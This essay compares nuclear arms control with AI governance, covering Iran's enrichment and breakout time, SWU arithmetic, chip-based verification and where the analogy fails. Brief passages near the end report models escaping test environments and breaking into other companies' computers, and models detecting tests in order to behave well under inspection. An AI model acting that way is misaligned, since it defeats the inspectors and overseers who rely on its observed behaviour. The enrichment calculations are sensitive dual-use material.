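In 2023 Altman and his two colleagues proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, for AI projects above some threshold of ability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how companies deploy their AI. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. In 2024 a UN advisory body judged that such an agency was not yet needed, but that governments might want one if the risks became more serious.

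On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

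The 22 original signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, but not the United States or China (The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). The Call is not binding and does not define its thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

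The missing signatures matter more than they would have for the IAEA, because an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their own choosing to the IAEA. New START, under which two rivals inspected each other, is the closer precedent in this respect.

At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, advised against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". He proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI incidents and near misses, as airlines do (CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* also argues for aviation as a model, because AI is already part of daily life and nuclear technology never was. Aviation rules are a good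 guide to learning from accidents, but they are less useful against a government that wants to hide what it is doing.

In November France led a separate declaration, the Paris call, in which companies including Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The UN General Assembly is due to discuss AI informally on 15 December, but governments have not decided who would enforce any rules (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

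### What AI inspectors would check

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement follow the same steps as nuclear safeguards, with chips in place of nuclear material.

| Check | Nuclear counterpart | What exists | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declaration of material | Makers' sales records and customs data | An international register that follows each chip |
| Declared training runs | Operators' accounts | Developers must notify the EU of models above its threshold | Advance notice between rival governments |
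| Data-centre inspection | Inspection of plants | Satellite images of large sites | Visits by foreign inspectors |
| Tamper-evident logs | Seals and cameras | Chips that can prove which software they are running | Logs that show what a chip trained without revealing secrets |
| Tests of models | Laboratory samples | Tests by AISI and others, with the company's consent | Agreed tests whose results would bind governments |

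A log is tamper-evident if each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, because changing an old entry means the later codes no longer match. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors use similar codes to check AI training. Each chip would occasionally store a short code calculated from the weights it was working on, and the developer would save copies of the training run. Inspectors would read the codes from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check that the codes matched. A chip used for a secret run would hold a code that did not match.

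Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of a data centre's chips. If 1% were missing or had done undeclared work, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the building held 10,000 chips or a million. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them, whereas plutonium left in a plant's pipes is hard to measure.

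Undeclared sites are again the harder problem. Baker considers three ways to cheat: sending chips to an undeclared site, running them there, and tampering with chips at a known site. A secret data centre large enough for a frontier training run should be easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant, because it would use tens of megawatts, while a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year needs less than one megawatt. But a secret project could spread smuggled chips over several ordinary-looking buildings. People who worked on it might then be the best source of information, as they often were in the nuclear cases, so an agreement would need to protect whistleblowers.

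### How ready the methods are

Baker concluded in 2023 that substantial preparation could bring the difficulty of AI verification down to about that of nuclear verification, which governments managed. Engineers would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's data or making the chips too expensive. By his rough estimate, inspections would then cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards. In the longer *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

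The parts that do exist have weaknesses. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use less than $1,000 of equipment to steal the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what they are running. The attack also undermined the equivalent proofs from Nvidia's chips. A government that owns the data centre has that physical access, so inspectors would also need seals and cameras around the chips.

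Methods for checking what a model can do are less developed than methods for counting chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw a comparison with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from a similar missile that was permitted. Experts from both countries could check that measurement. No comparable test can yet show that an AI system is safe before it does harm, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. An agreement that limits computing power could avoid this problem, but one based on the Call's proposed capability thresholds could not.

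Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident, and argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. This is plausible where companies cooperate with the auditors, but verifying limits on a government determined to cheat is much harder.

Baker advises starting with an incomplete system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards covered only some reactors at first, and Washington and Moscow inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But the IAEA took about 35 years to go from its first inspections to the Additional Protocol, and governments agreed to the protocol only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. AI may change too fast for such a slow approach. Sharing incident reports would build some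 trust but would not give inspectors practice with chips. A register of large computing clusters and trial visits to a few data centres would be closer to what the IAEA started with.

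## How long does a state need to build a bomb once it decides to?

Inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, so their warning has to come early enough for other governments to act. How early it has to come depends on how much of the work the state has already done. Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb once it decides to build one. A state has latency if it has the technology and material for a bomb but has not built one.

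Breakout time covers only the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Engineers still have to turn uranium gas into metal, shape it and surround it with explosives that fire at the same instant. A missile warhead must also be small and tough enough to survive the flight. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks but would need several more months to produce a weapon. Analysts concentrate on the material because enrichment plants are easier to find and inspect than the small workshops where a bomb could be assembled.

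### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of uranium, called the feed, and splits it into P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste. Let f, p and w be the shares of U-235 in each. The work required, in separative work units (SWU), is

SWU = P V(p) + W V(w) − F V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a mixture of half U-235 and half U-238 and grows as the mixture moves away from that balance. Because no uranium is lost in the plant, F = P + W and F = P(p − w)/(f − w).

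One significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Suppose a state starts from natural uranium (f = 0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in the waste. It needs 6,063 kg of feed, and the work is

27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,063 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

If it starts from 60% uranium and leaves 5% in the waste, it needs only 43 kg of feed:

27.8 × 1.758 + 15.2 × 2.650 − 42.9 × 0.081 ≈ 85 SWU.

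That is less than a sixtieth of the work. The next table shows the work needed to turn natural uranium into enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235, at each enrichment level.

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of U-235 | Work so far | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
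| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20% U-235. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 20% it has four, so the plant has already removed nearly all of the unwanted atoms.

### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran began enrichment with centrifuge designs from the Khan network. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the American government estimated its breakout time at two to three months. In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that aimed to lengthen the breakout time to at least a year for the first ten years. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

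The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to that level (203 kg of uranium). Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. It also poured concrete into the core of a reactor suited to making plutonium.

The one-year breakout time follows from the formula. Each of the old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would need 14 months to make material for one bomb from natural uranium. Enriching the permitted stockpile had already taken about 940 SWU, so starting from it would cut the time to just under a year. If the deal had capped only the centrifuges, Iran could have shortened its breakout time by stockpiling low-enriched uranium.

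Iran could also have tried to build a secret plant. The deal therefore gave inspectors access to its uranium mines for 25 years and its centrifuge workshops for 20, and Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the militias it supported abroad. Iran kept to the enrichment limits for another year, then began exceeding them in steps. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February, and reached 60% in April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

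By September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 12 days, using 40 kg of 60% enriched uranium and three or four groups of advanced centrifuges, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). The stockpile had done most to shorten the time, since a plant that did 85 separative work units (SWU) in 12 days would have needed about two years to make the same material from natural uranium.

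On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had reported that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. A leaked early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at about two years. A Washington institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

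Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the deal that let any member restore the old UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. The Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, have applied again since 28 September 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that Iran calls the step "null and void".

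American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with IAEA head Rafael Grossi advising on verification. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April. On 4 December there was still no deal, the American naval blockade was still in place, and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

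### What the IAEA can and cannot confirm

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. By the agency's measure, this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Iran also had 184 kg enriched to up to 20% and about six tonnes enriched to up to 5%.

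The agency does not know where this uranium is or how much of it survived. It believes more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Before the strikes, Iran stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month but has not seen this stock for almost a year and a half.

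Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. IAEA inspectors have never visited it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since it lost access to the workshops in February 2021.

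Iran's uncounted centrifuges may matter more than the 22,000 destroyed ones. If an advanced centrifuge does about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, some 200 of them could turn 43 kg of 60% uranium into enough material for a bomb in a month. Iran would need to recover the uranium and connect the centrifuges correctly, and it might be caught doing so. It could also skip further enrichment and use the 60% uranium in a bomb, though the bomb would be bigger and heavier.

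Some evidence is more reassuring. Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. According to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), the Washington institute judged in May that the war had badly set back Iran's ability to make the weapon itself by wrecking facilities and killing key staff. But satellites and intelligence agencies can miss a small site, and work on the weapon itself is the hardest to detect.

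Inspectors have returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station but can learn little there about the missing uranium. Iran refuses access to the bombed sites while it remains under threat, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as legal cover for their attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes that military action has followed such findings twice in 18 months. In September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, but Russia and China can veto any action there.

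### Was the deal a success?

Supporters of the 2015 deal point out that Iran's breakout time rose to about a year and that inspectors repeatedly confirmed Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60% only after the United States left the deal.

Critics answer that the deal only postponed the problem. President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that after about 13 years, once Iran had advanced centrifuges, its breakout time would shrink almost to zero. The deal left Iran with its plants and trained engineers, and lifting sanctions gave its government more money. Israeli officials also cite the secret files on past weapons work that Iran had kept and that Israeli spies took from Tehran in 2018.

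The deal's critics were right about its expiry dates, but leaving it brought on the danger sooner. Iran enriched to 60% in 2021, ten years before the deal would have let it go above 3.67%. The strikes destroyed far more equipment than the deal had removed, but they ended the inspections that tracked the uranium. The strongest argument for the deal may be that it gave time to negotiate a longer one, though nobody knows whether Iran would have agreed to that.

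### Japan, and whether latency protects a state

Japan has been close to a bomb for decades without causing a crisis. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan also has an enrichment plant and builds large rockets. A 1969 internal foreign ministry paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. But Japan applies the Additional Protocol, and for about twenty years the IAEA has concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

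Japan already has plutonium, but a government study that a Japanese newspaper disclosed in 2006 estimated that the country would need at least three to five years to design and build a trial warhead. Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors, which makes it harder to use in a weapon.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that latency can help deter rivals but can also provoke conflict and arms races. A rival may hold back for fear of pushing a latent state into building the bomb, or it may attack before the state can finish. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that a state very close to a bomb has trouble bargaining because others no longer believe its promise to stop.

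Iran fits the second half of both arguments. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation expert, told Scientific American after the February attack that Iran's leaders had not seemed keen to rebuild the enrichment programme quickly, and they were attacked anyway. *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that Trump said in November he would "absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, if strikes resumed, although the United States had seen no real activity there.

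Japan's case suggests that intentions and inspections matter as much as how close a state is to a bomb. Japan is an American ally with no hidden programme, while Iran had concealed plants and threatened Israel. Attacking a state that could build a bomb can also make it more determined to do so. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a much larger secret programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack.

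### Breakout time for AI

For an AI agreement, breakout time would run from the day a country stops complying to the day it has a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. If training requires C operations, and the country has N chips that each perform r operations a second at a utilisation rate u, the time is

T = C / (N r u).

Suppose that the dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the country has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 35% utilisation. Then

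T = 5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, so the changes in the next table are more informative than the starting figure.

| Case | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | As above | 165 days |
| Better algorithms | Two years of progress cut the computation to an eighth | 21 days |
| Existing weights | The country starts from a permitted model and needs only a fifth of the computation | 33 days |
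| Larger cluster | 500,000 chips | 33 days |
| All three | | About 20 hours |

The last figure covers only the computation, and engineers would need much longer to prepare the run and fix what went wrong. That work resembles making the weapon after enriching the uranium. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A country without experience of such experiments would take longer, but one that had kept experimenting under the agreement might not.

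Existing model weights are like Iran's 60% enriched uranium in that most of the work is already done. But Iran could give up access to its surplus uranium by shipping it to Russia, while a government that handed over a model's weights could keep a copy.

The agreement works only if breakout takes longer than other governments need to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. If detecting takes one month, agreeing two and acting one, they need about four months. The starting case leaves six weeks to spare, but any one of the changes in the table would use that up. To keep breakout time at four months after an eightfold improvement in algorithms, the agreement would have to stop any country from assembling more than about 17,000 such chips.

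Governments could instead respond faster. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner regularly receives a new licence code, so the other parties could stop a training run by withholding the code. Chips already in use lack this feature, and a government with physical access to the chips might find a way to bypass it.

Longer warning would also be wasted if governments still disagreed about how to respond, as they did while the IAEA reported each step of Iran's enrichment from 2019. Daley proposes agreeing beforehand on the response to a serious breach, and the plan would have to cover the case in which a leading power is the first to leave the agreement.

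## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" turned the nuclear comparison into a policy question in 2023, and scholars have argued about it since. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics most often object that AI is useful for almost everything, that it is digital, that private companies build it, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Some of these objections weaken the comparison more than others.

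### One technology for every purpose

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nonproliferation is easier for nuclear technology than for AI because nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, two steps they claim have no peaceful purpose. AI has no such step, since a model that helps chemists find a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

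Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in AI Frontiers, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. More than a billion people already use AI, so any broad restriction would have far more opponents than nuclear rules have had.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the sharp line in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* She finds that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line lay. The record supports her. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Iran still claims a right to enrich. Japan extracts plutonium for reactor fuel under IAEA inspection, so one of Klyman and Piliero's two steps does have a peaceful purpose. Enriching uranium for an ordinary power station also takes more than half the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Governments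 chose a point on a continuous scale and negotiated over it for decades.

Nuclear negotiators had a physical scale to negotiate over, since inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67% or 60%. AI developers instead try to build the limit into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals cheaply with a little more training, so the limit works only while the developer keeps the weights to itself.

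Drawing a line between models is more practical. Most everyday tasks do not need the most capable model, and Anthropic could withhold Mythos without cutting off its ordinary customers. The dual-use objection is therefore strong against any plan for most countries to do without AI, but much weaker against a limit on the few strongest systems. It will become stronger against such a limit if businesses come to depend on the newest models.

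### Chips and fissile material

The next objection is that AI has nothing like uranium. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons require special materials, and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, so they expect inspections like the IAEA's to fail. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get anywhere else.

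People who want to govern AI through computing power answer that software needs chips. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, governments can detect chips, deny them to particular buyers and count them. Only a few firms can supply the best ones. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material.

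The table compares fissile material with chips. The figures for fissile stocks are approximate and come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The number of chips is a cautious guess based on sales, because nobody keeps a register of them.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive, and leaves particles that show how enriched it was | Not radioactive; large clusters use tens of megawatts, small ones resemble other server rooms |
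| Shelf life | Half-life of 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 700 million for U-235 | Owners usually write them off within about six years |
| Substitutes | Hardly any | Slower chips in larger numbers, rented chips, better algorithms |
| Amount in the world | About 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium | Probably more than ten million |
| Reuse | An explosion consumes it | A chip can train one model after another |

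Chips compare worst with nuclear material on detectability. Radiation detectors at a border may pick up plutonium but not chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state with enough chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would use about 7 megawatts. Chips' computing power per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same computing power would need less than 2 megawatts in three years. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres.

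Chips become outdated faster than plutonium, which at first helps those restricting access to them. A country that stole plutonium in 1970 could still use it, while a country cut off from new chips falls behind within a few years as its rivals buy faster ones. But old chips keep working, and better algorithms make them more useful. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, that ability would need 1/64 as much after four years. A limit on chips would therefore need regular revision, while the IAEA's threshold for plutonium can stay the same for decades.

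Small losses from existing stocks matter less for AI chips than for fissile material. One per cent of the world's fissile material would make more than a thousand bombs, while one per cent of ten million chips is 100,000, enough for one large training project at a time. The difference is narrower than these figures imply because a chip can be used again and most fissile material already belongs to nuclear-armed states.

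Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add that the chip monopoly is temporary because Chinese firms can eventually learn to make their own. This is probably right, but it doesn't distinguish chips from uranium as clearly as they suggest. Groves controlled nearly all the known uranium, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb before long. Export controls delayed a rival in both cases.

The comparison fails most clearly for the finished product. Every new bomb needs more fissile material, but a copy of a model needs only storage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in about 13 minutes. Thirteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold it. The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep up to sixteen such chips without registering them, so a thief could run a stolen copy of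 that size without exceeding the treaty's limit on unregistered chips.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) concludes that AI rules must work at "software speed" because AI is easy to copy. Preventing copies would be more useful, because no inspectorate can collect them all afterwards. Chips are therefore a reasonable counterpart to fissile material for preventing the next dangerous model, but a poor one for containing a model whose weights have leaked.

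### Companies in place of a state project

The US government paid for the first bombs, owned the factories and decided what to do with the weapons, whereas AI companies raise their own money and sell to the public. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

The sums have since grown. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's was above $65 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. That total is more than fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project through 1945, adjusted for inflation.

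When companies own the technology, their products show competitors what is possible, as o1 did, but the companies can keep their methods and unreleased models secret from their own government. Truman's officials could ask Groves how many bombs the United States had, whereas officials today depend on what AI companies choose to tell them, unless a law requires more.

Experts advising on AI may also be closer to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes were, a concern McNamara (2024) raises in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. McNamara credits experts with helping to persuade President Biden to replace voluntary guidelines with binding rules in October 2023, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

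Gibbons compares the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone with the power of AI company heads to release a model that criminals might misuse on a large scale. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. The comparison usefully shows how few people make these decisions, but a launch kills within the hour, while the harm from a model depends on what its users do. The experts she quotes see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful general tool.

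A state would also find it harder to stop AI development than nuclear development. In 1946 Congress could put the whole atomic industry under a civilian commission because the government already owned it and nobody was making a profit from it. Stopping AI development now would mean overriding investors, customers and some of the most valuable companies in the world. The government would still have strong means of doing so, since it can license products and restrict chips, and there are only a few large developers.

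Nuclear power may therefore be a better precedent here than nuclear weapons. Private companies run reactors, but they need a licence and must show regulators that the plants are safe. Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting such rules to AI. One proposal would make developers prove that particular risks stay below a set level. Another would adapt the laws that make reactor operators liable for accidents and require them to carry insurance. Rinaldi (2026) reports in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* that Yoshua Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy at the UN Security Council in September.

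AI's commercial origin seriously weakens comparisons with the Manhattan Project, but it barely affects the argument for licensing, because governments already license private companies that handle dangerous technology.

### Danger without a unit or a Hiroshima

IAEA inspectors know that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that this is because a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, but an old AI model doesn't.

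The contrast is too sharp, because countries such as Japan and Iran have gained influence, or run into trouble, by being close to a bomb. The significant quantity of nuclear material is also a convention, and a skilled designer can make a bomb with less, but it is based on measurements that rivals can repeat. The computing thresholds in AI laws measure the computation used to train a model, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. This makes it hard to define a violation, though governments could still agree on a deliberately cautious threshold.

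In June 2023, Afina and Lewis also argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved how dangerous nuclear weapons were, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. Models have since escaped test environments and broken into other companies' computers, which is evidence that developers can lose control of them for a time, but not that AI could end civilisation.

Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A visible disaster can start an arms race as well as negotiations. The bombing also spurred Stalin's crash programme, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA.

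*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody had seen it happen, and the scientists who proposed it in the 1980s relied on computer models that other scientists disputed. Gorbachev later said this research had encouraged him to act. Leaders can therefore respond to a danger known only from calculations, though Gorbachev already had other reasons to want disarmament.

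The lack of a demonstration of the danger makes agreement on AI slower and less certain, but still possible. The lack of a unit to measure is the more lasting problem, because even after everyone agrees that the danger is real, a treaty needs a rule that inspectors can check.

### A lasting winner and a system that resists control

Nuclear rivals eventually reached a point where more weapons brought little advantage, as Robert McNamara's estimates of damage showed. Klyman and Piliero say AI differs because its advantages do not level off in this way. Superintelligence might even become what Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls a "wonder weapon", able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

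The possibility of a permanent win would damage arms control more than any other difference between AI and nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A government that expects to win permanently has no reason to accept equal limits, and its rival would rightly fear waiting.

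The evidence that anyone can gain a permanent lead in AI is weak so far. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, and it is uncertain whether AI that speeds up AI research would change that. But governments act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief in a lasting lead could block an agreement just as a real lead could.

Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety during a technology race can increase the total risk, because developers feel confident enough to release less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in this model because they race more recklessly, whereas parity made nuclear arms control easier.

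Finally, an AI system might try to mislead inspectors, which a warhead cannot do because it has no goals. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when someone is testing them, so a model could behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards. Inspectors can use the methods of nuclear safeguards to count the chips a model runs on, but not to determine what it will do.

Rivals could also cooperate to prevent loss of control, since both would suffer from it. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that a country would be glad for its competitors to have. But the locks only had to stop people from using a weapon that could not act on its own. An AI equivalent would have to restrain the system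 itself, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a system more capable than its designers.

### What the critics and defenders want

Those who reject the nuclear model still want AI governed. Afina and Lewis suggest national regulators like the US Food and Drug Administration and an international panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn prefer to work through existing bodies, and cite those for aviation and telecommunications as models. Klyman and Piliero would focus more on limiting what governments do with AI than on limiting who has it. They cite the 2015 promise by Obama and Xi that neither the US nor China would steal trade secrets by hacking, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

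These models suit problems that most governments and companies want to solve, but they offer less protection against a government that cheats. American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 promise within a few years, and there were no inspections to settle the matter. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of their disagreement with people who want nuclear-style controls is therefore about whether such a system is likely soon. A government that expected one soon would need more than product standards.

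Röhrlich draws lessons from nuclear history but does not treat it as a blueprint for AI. She points out that countries adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones. Daley similarly borrows ways of monitoring and declaring activity without assuming that AI rivals will behave like nuclear ones. Hatz argues that the analogy supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She adds that even the differences are instructive. They are, but if a failed comparison also counts as a lesson, the analogy can never be wrong. It is safest to use the analogy to find specific questions, such as who must reveal what first, and then answer them with evidence about AI.

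Others want to copy the nuclear institutions for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would keep the most advanced chips from countries outside it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules do for nuclear equipment.

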